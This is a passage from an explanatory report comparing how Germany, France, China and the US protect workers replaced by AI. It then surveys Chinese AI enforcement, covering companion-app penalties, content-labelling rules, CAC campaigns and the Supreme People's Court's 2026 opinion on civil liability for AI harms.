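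The council's strongest right over new technology is that the company needs its agreement before introducing a system that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. This gives the council leverage when a company wants to use a chatbot that records how staff handle the cases passed to them. But in January 2024 a labour court in Hamburg refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through private accounts, because the employer could not see what they did in those accounts.

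A works council can't veto the layoffs, but it can often force the company to agree to a social plan, which typically provides severance and sometimes training. If the company only cuts staff at a site with 300 employees, the council has this right once the cuts reach 15% of the staff or 60 people, so 40 would be too few. This threshold doesn't apply if the company also introduces fundamentally new working methods, and replacing a telephone team with a chatbot arguably counts as that.

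#### France

French law names technological change as an economic ground for dismissal, so a company doesn't have to be losing money to replace someone with AI. But it must first try to retrain the employee and find them another job.

Since the company has at least 50 employees and plans at least ten redundancies within 30 days, it must also draw up a "job protection plan" with measures such as redeployment and training. It must consult the works council (*comité social et économique*), which has two months to respond to a plan of this size, and then send the plan to the labour authority for approval. Without approval, the dismissals are void. For a year, dismissed workers can ask for priority for suitable vacancies.

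French companies must also consult their works councils before introducing new technology. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre, near Paris, temporarily suspended a company's AI tools because the company had begun piloting them before the consultation was over.

Practice varies much more elsewhere in Europe. In *The role of the OECD in evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence*, a report for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, Karamanli (2026) makes a non-binding proposal that workers help assess the impact of any AI likely to affect them significantly before it is deployed.

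### What the EU AI Act does not cover

The AI Act regulates software that makes or supports decisions about workers. Its list of high-risk systems includes AI that screens job applicants, assigns tasks based on personal traits, evaluates performance, or helps decide on promotion and dismissal. Employers who use such systems will have to arrange human oversight and tell staff about them beforehand.

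None of this restricts replacing workers with AI. The chatbot that takes over the support team's work is not high-risk merely because 40 people lose their jobs, although a program that ranked the company's employees and recommended which 40 to dismiss would be.

These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has postponed them:

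| High-risk AI systems | New date |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, including employment | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

According to the regulation, the rules were delayed because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. The rules apply to a private employer's ranking software that was on the market before December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that.

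Until then, European workers have some protection against dismissal by algorithm. EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that have legal effects, and the AI Act has banned most emotion recognition at work since February 2025. California's SB 947, which Governor Newsom signed on the same day as SB 951, similarly bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) describes it as a ban on relying on AI to decide to fire someone. This is slightly too broad, because an employer may still rely mainly on the software if a person corroborates the result.

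### Does China protect workers more?

Guang Li, a specialist in Chinese employment law at Taylor Wessing's Munich office, told Michigan Public that Chinese law is "to some extent" even more protective of employees than the law in Germany, Europe and the United States. The comparison below is for the 40-person team, with payments for someone with eight years' service.

| | United States | Germany | France | China |
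|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | None | Urgent operational requirements | Economic ground, including technological change | Major technological innovation, under Article 41 |
| Individual notice | None federally; probably 90 days in New York | 3 months | 2 months | None fixed, but 30 days' warning to the union or all staff |
| Consultation | None without a union | Works council | Works council | Union or all staff |
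| Public authority | None federally; notice in some states | Notice | Approval | Report |
| Severance | None | About 4 months' pay by the usual formula | 2 months' pay, plus anything in the plan | 8 months' pay, within the statutory cap |
| Getting the job back | No, unless the dismissal broke another law | Yes, if the dismissal was invalid | Yes, if the plan lacked approval | Yes, if the dismissal was unlawful and the contract can continue |

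#### The legal ground

Chinese law is stricter than German or French law when an employer replaces one or two people. A German or French employer can cite automation to justify dismissing a single translator, provided it has no other job for her. In the known Chinese cases, employers who cited automation lost. China also has no exemption for small firms, while a German business with ten employees needs no such reason.

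For a team of 40 this advantage mostly disappears, because the Chinese company can use Article 41. Only the French company needs official approval for its plan.

#### The money

China's statutory severance is twice the usual German formula and four times the French minimum. German workers make up much of the difference through longer notice. Notice and severance together come to seven months' pay in Germany, four in France and eight in China. A good social plan can easily close the remaining gap. China's cap on severance also reduces payments to high earners.

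Support after a layoff matters as much. A German with eight years' contributions can usually draw about 60% of her former net pay for a year, or 67% if she has children. In China, eight years' contributions can bring up to 18 months of unemployment benefit, but the benefit is normally below the local minimum wage, so someone who earned 20,000 yuan a month would see her income fall steeply.

#### Unions and strikes

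All legal unions in China belong to the All-China Federation of Trade Unions, which the Communist Party leads, and workers are not allowed to set up a rival. A company union can still be useful. In Kang's case in Yantai, the union objected to the dismissal in writing. But these unions are unlikely to organise a national campaign against automation the party supports.

China removed the right to strike from its constitution in 1982. Striking is not a crime in itself, but employers may dismiss strikers for breaking company rules, and organisers risk prosecution for disturbing public order. In Germany, a union may call a strike for better severance terms when a company announces layoffs, and in France workers have a constitutional right to strike.

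Even the United States gives workers more freedom to strike over automation than China, where port workers have no lawful way to do so. American employers can permanently replace people who strike over pay or conditions, which makes striking risky, but organised workers have used strikes to limit technology. Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts struck for three days in October 2024, and the contract they won the following year restricts automation in the ports.

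#### Enforcement

As Friedman's criticism suggests, Chinese employees must usually enforce the law themselves. German workers also have to sue, but the labour court is supposed to hold a conciliation hearing within two weeks. A works council may also have spotted the employer's mistakes before anyone lost a job, though fewer than half of private-sector employees have one. In France, the authority checks the plan before the first dismissal.

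American workers have fewer legal protections to enforce, but New York's requirement of 90 days' notice is binding, whereas China's Employment Opinion only encourages a buffer period.

The claim that China protects workers from AI more than the West does is therefore right about the United States, at least for the great majority of American workers, who have no union. It is partly right about Britain, where redundancy is also a valid reason for dismissal and the statutory payment for most workers is about a week's pay per year of service, with a cap. Compared with Germany and France, China gives more protection to a single employee whom a company wants to replace with software, and perhaps a larger severance payment. A support team of 40 would be better off in Germany or France, where it could bargain over the layoff plan and strike before a chatbot replaced it.

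## Penalties, enforcement and civil liability

The largest fine in the Companion Measures is 200,000 yuan (about US$30,000), which is a minute or two of revenue for a big technology company. Regulators can hurt a company far more by closing a service or by applying the data laws, which allow fines of up to 5% of annual revenue. People harmed by AI can also sue, and judges have had national guidance for deciding these cases since September 2026.

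### From a summons to a closure

The Companion Measures, which the law firm City-Yuwa has translated in full into Japanese, provide for these steps, roughly from mildest to most severe:

1. Officials summon the company's legal representative or top manager to talks (约谈) if they find a considerable safety risk or an incident. Talks are not formally a penalty, but the company has to fix the problem.
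2. They issue a warning or criticise the company in an official notice.
3. They order it to correct the breach by a deadline.
4. They require it to suspend new registrations or other related services.
5. App stores refuse the app, attach a warning to it, suspend it or remove it.
6. If the company refuses to correct the breach, or the case is serious, officials order it to stop the service.
7. They may add a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. If the breach endangered someone's life or health and caused harm, they must add one of 100,000 to 200,000 yuan.

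Officials can order closure for a serious breach without taking lesser steps first. An app store must act against a companion app that breaks the rules without waiting for a penalty decision.

As Article 30 is worded, the fine is added to an order to stop the service, so a company can't pay it and keep the service running. The 2023 Measures contain no fines of their own, and their last step is an order to suspend the service.

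### When the heavier penalties apply

Under Article 30, the small fines apply only if no statute or State Council regulation sets a penalty for the breach.

| Breach by a companion provider | Law that sets the penalty | Maximum fine for the company |
|---|---|---|
| It offers a 16-year-old a virtual girlfriend and does nothing else wrong | Companion Measures | 200,000 yuan |
| It lures minors into addiction | Law on the Protection of Minors | 1 million yuan, or ten times the illegal gains if these reach 1 million |
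| It fails to stop illegal content, with especially serious consequences | Cybersecurity Law | 10 million yuan |
| It processes a 12-year-old's data without a guardian's consent, in a serious case | Personal Information Protection Law | 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover |

The boundary between the first two rows is uncertain, because a regulator could argue that a virtual girlfriend is addictive by nature. If one act breaks several laws, the authorities can fine the company only once, under the law with the highest fine.

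Mills (2026), in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, lists the 10 million yuan maximum among the changes to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect on 1 January. Previously, a company that failed to stop illegal content could be fined at most 500,000 yuan. The fine is now 50,000 to 500,000 yuan for an ordinary breach, up to 2 million if the company refuses to correct it or the case is serious, and 2 to 10 million if the consequences are especially serious. The managers responsible can be fined up to 1 million yuan each.

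The legislature wrote this provision for content that users publish, so a company could dispute whether it covers a chatbot's own answers. The law's new article on AI carries no fine. The amendments also refer to the general leniency rules, under which regulators may leave a first offence unpunished if it did little harm and the company corrects it promptly.

Fines under the data laws can be very large. In July 2022 the CAC fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8.026 billion yuan, between 4% and 5% of its revenue the previous year.

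### The maximum fines for one large company

Suppose a company with a yearly revenue of $10 billion develops advanced models and runs a companion app in China, Europe and California.

| Law | Maximum | Share of revenue | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion Measures | $30,000 | 0.0003% | A minute and a half |
| Cybersecurity Law | $1.5 million | 0.015% | 79 minutes |
| Personal Information Protection Law | $500 million | 5% | 18 days |
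| EU AI Act, prohibited practices | $700 million | 7% | 26 days |
| EU AI Act, most other duties | $300 million | 3% | 11 days |
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.01% | 53 minutes |
| California, SB 243, if 20,000 users each win $1,000 | $20 million | 0.2% | 18 hours |

The rows cover different breaches, so they don't show how much each place would fine the same one. *AI Regulation China Sets 24 Civil Liability Rules* (Mills, 2026) gives the EU maximum as 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher. That maximum applies only to prohibited practices, such as exploiting a child's age in a way likely to cause significant harm. The limit for most other breaches is 3% or €15 million. China's data law does not specify whether its 5% refers to worldwide turnover.

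Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, the state's law on catastrophic risk. Under SB 243, its law on companion chatbots, users sue on their own behalf and must each prove an actual injury. A missed reminder to take a break will often injure nobody, so 20,000 successful claims would require a very bad product. But total damages grow with the number of injured users, and the company can't predict them from the statute.

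The fines in China's AI rules are trivial, but a company that also mishandles personal data can face significant ones. A companion app could easily do this.

### Do suspensions matter more than fines?

For most breaches of the AI rules, a closure can cost a company far more than a fine. If a companion app brings in $100 million a year, closing it for 30 days costs about $8 million in sales, some 270 times the maximum fine. A company with other products can absorb that loss, but a start-up whose only product is the app might not survive it.

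Suspending new registrations has a smaller effect at first, because existing users keep their access. But an app that normally loses 5% of its users a month, and can't replace them, has about 74% left after six months.

In July 2021, before it fined Didi, the regulator had the company's app removed from stores and stopped it from registering new users. The ban on new users lasted until January 2023. Didi's revenue fell from about 174 billion yuan in 2021 to 141 billion in 2022. The drop was four times the fine, though pandemic lockdowns probably caused part of it.

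Removing an app from a store has limits too. The app stays on phones that already have it, the website may keep running, and a large corporate group can direct its customers to another of its products. A fine of 5% of turnover would also hurt the company in the table more than losing its companion app for a year.

The regulator can also act quickly, because it can suspend a service without going to court. A lawsuit against the suspension doesn't normally put it on hold, so a company that was wrongly suspended may lose months of business before a court rules in its favor. California's SB 53 and SB 243 don't let officials shut down a chatbot in this way.

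### Labels on the screen and in the file

China's most visible enforcement against AI companies in 2026 concerned the labelling of AI-generated content. Since 1 September 2025, providers have had to add an explicit label that people can see or hear, such as the words "generated by AI" on a picture or a spoken notice in a recording. They must also add an implicit label to the file's metadata, stating that the content is synthetic and identifying the provider and the item.

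A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, requires the label text on an image to be at least 5% as high as the image's shorter side, so a picture of 1,000 by 1,500 pixels needs letters at least 50 pixels high. On a video, the label must stay on screen for at least two seconds.

Platforms that distribute content must check its metadata for an AI label. If they find one, they tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If there is no label but the uploader declares the content synthetic, they mark it as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither a label nor a declaration but they detect traces of AI, they mark it as suspected AI-generated. Users must declare synthetic content when they post it, and nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label.

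A provider may leave out the visible label if a user asks for a clean image, as a designer working on a poster might, and the user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling. The metadata label stays in the file, and the provider must keep a record for at least six months of who received the file.

In April 2026 the CAC told local authorities to act against several apps that had not met these requirements, including the video editor Jianying, the image and video generator Jimeng AI and the companion app Maoxiang, all three owned by ByteDance. According to Mills, they received correction orders and warnings. These are among the mildest sanctions available, and the labelling rules have no fines of their own, but the choice of targets suggests that big companies can't expect the regulator to overlook them.

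Mills' November survey of Chinese enforcement covers the Companion Measures, which had then been in effect for three and a half months, but mentions no penalty under them. The survey is short and could easily have missed a local case. The largest companies had also closed their companion features by then, which left regulators with fewer prominent targets.

### What the official counts show

The CAC also enforces its rules through campaigns. In April 2025 it began one against the misuse of AI. That June it announced that the first phase had led to action against more than 3,500 AI products, the removal of over 960,000 items of illegal content, and sanctions on more than 3,700 accounts.

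These figures measure how much work officials did. They omit the number of products officials checked, so we can't calculate what share broke the rules. If the next campaign removed twice as many items, companies might have become more careless, or the CAC might have assigned more staff. "Action" can mean anything from a warning to a closure.

Filing totals have a similar weakness, because they don't show whether the chatbots still pass the tests a year later. The number of filed services rose from 796 in February 2026, according to Mills, to 1,245 in October.

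Outsiders can check compliance with some of the rules. A researcher can generate 200 images with an app, download them, and look for both the visible label and the metadata label. If 20 images lack at least one, the app's failure rate is about 10%, give or take four percentage points. Files downloaded directly from the app are more reliable for this test than images found online, because a screenshot or a platform's compression may have stripped the metadata. The researcher can also upload labelled files to see which platforms warn viewers, compare the apps in a store with the CAC's public list, and check whether a companion app shows its reminder after two hours.

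Age checks are harder to test, because accounts depend on real phone numbers and a test with real children raises ethical problems. Outsiders also can't see training data, internal design goals or the safety assessments that companies send to the regulator. The public depends on official inspections to check these, or on a lawsuit that forces a company to produce its records.

### What the Supreme People's Court told judges

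The Supreme People's Court's opinion of September 2026 took effect the day it was published. According to the court's announcement, it is based on statutes such as the Civil Code and the Copyright Law. The opinion has 24 articles. Articles 3 to 11 deal mainly with harm to people and consumers, and Articles 12 to 16 with intellectual property. The rest cover general principles, evidence, crime and guidance to lower courts.

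The wrongs it covers include:

- cloning someone's recognisable face or voice without consent, or using a clone to damage a person's reputation;
- "box opening" (网络开盒), which means exposing someone's private details online;
- using an algorithm to charge customers unreasonably different prices for the same thing;
- selling goods with a fake celebrity;
- injuries from defective AI products such as self-driving cars;
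- AI output that infringes copyright.

A buyer deceived by a fake celebrity can claim punitive damages, normally three times the price under consumer law. Someone who paid 200 yuan for a face cream could get a refund and another 600 yuan.

Developers can generally train a model on personal information that is already lawfully public without infringing the person's rights, if the use stays within reasonable limits and the person hasn't clearly refused. They need consent if the use has a major effect on the person. 人民法院报, the courts' newspaper, adds that someone who publishes code modules free as open source, and openly explains their functions and safety risks, may escape liability.

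#### How judges decide who was at fault

Unless a statute provides otherwise, the injured person has to show that the defendant was at fault. In *规则转译*, a Legal Daily commentary, law professor Sun Haoliang (2026) says judges should consider the setting in which people use the system, its autonomy, the technology's transparency, the risk and its reach, and whether the defendant had the technical means to prevent the harm.

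A chatbot that suggests doses of medicine therefore requires more care than one that suggests recipes. But Sun stresses that the fault rule still applies even to medical and financial chatbots. Physical products come under product liability. If a delivery robot crushes someone's foot, the injured person has to prove that the robot had a defect and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless.

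The evidence is usually on the company's servers, which could make a right to sue worthless. Courts can therefore collect evidence themselves when a party can't get it. If a company withholds its records without good reason, the judge may accept the other side's account of what they contain. In copyright cases, the copyright owner must produce initial evidence that the AI generated the content and that the content is substantially similar to the work. A developer that denies infringement must then provide facts about its training data and how the model works, as a judge of the court told China Youth Daily. 程子姣, a commentator at the Beijing News, expects the value of the evidence rules to depend on how courts apply them.

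#### False output

A provider doesn't have to check every answer in advance. Zhou Jiahai, who heads the court's research office, told CCTV that providers can't foresee everything users will type and that they produce far too much output to screen. Their duty begins when the person concerned notifies them.

Suppose a chatbot shows users a false statement that a dentist in Chengdu has been convicted of fraud. She notifies the company, ideally including the question and the answer. She doesn't need to supply a web address, which the older rule for material on websites requires, because the answer isn't stored on a page. The company must then promptly take measures such as stopping the false answer. If it does nothing, it is liable for the harm this causes. If a rival manipulated the chatbot to produce the accusation, the rival is also liable.

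The rule is reasonable for a company that couldn't have known, but it may leave the dentist without compensation for the patients she lost before she found out. It also makes her responsible for monitoring a machine that may word the accusation differently each time.

人民法院报 reports that the court's judicial committee has not ruled out using Article 1197 of the Civil Code in the worst cases. Under that article, a service provider that knew or should have known of an infringement is liable even without a notice. A company that knew its model regularly invented convictions could therefore be liable before any victim complained. However, Article 1197 concerns infringements by users, so judges would have to interpret it broadly to cover a mistake that no user provoked.

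Article 8 of the Opinion explains how to use injunctions in urgent cases. For example, a woman whose face appears in a fake sexual video can ask a court to order the uploader, the platform and the AI provider to act immediately if she has evidence that delay would cause harm that is hard to repair.

#### Claims by children

人民法院报's account of the drafting mentions no special rule for minors. Children can still rely on the general rules, with their parents suing on their behalf. The child's age should affect how much care a judge expects of the provider, since the setting and the risk are both relevant. A provider that knew a user was 13 and still gave her a virtual boyfriend would have broken the Companion Measures. That breach would not by itself entitle her to damages, but it would be good evidence of fault. Her parents would still have to prove that the chatbot caused the harm, which is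 difficult if she was already unhappy.

#### What a successful claim is worth

In *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿*, published by the Shanghai Law Society, Xu Wei (2026) argues that providers should pay low damages because their fault is carelessness rather than intent and a private conversation usually reaches few people. Xu would normally exclude damages for mental distress. Instead of apologizing, the provider could send a correction to the users who saw the false content.

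The point about reach applies better to an obscure dentist than to a well-known surgeon whom thousands of people look up. The correction is a good idea because it would repair some of the damage to her reputation, but the company would have to search old conversations for her name to send it. Xu also writes that no Chinese court had yet decided a case about generative AI violating personality rights, but the ruling on invented criminal charges, which 人民法院报 had mentioned a month earlier, seems to be such a case.

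Damages can still exceed the fines. In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court awarded a voice actor 250,000 yuan for the use of their voice, in what Xinhua calls the country's first case on an AI-generated voice. That is more than the highest fine in the Companion Measures. Someone with a smaller loss has less reason to sue, because Chinese law guarantees no minimum award for such claims like the $1,000 in SB 243.
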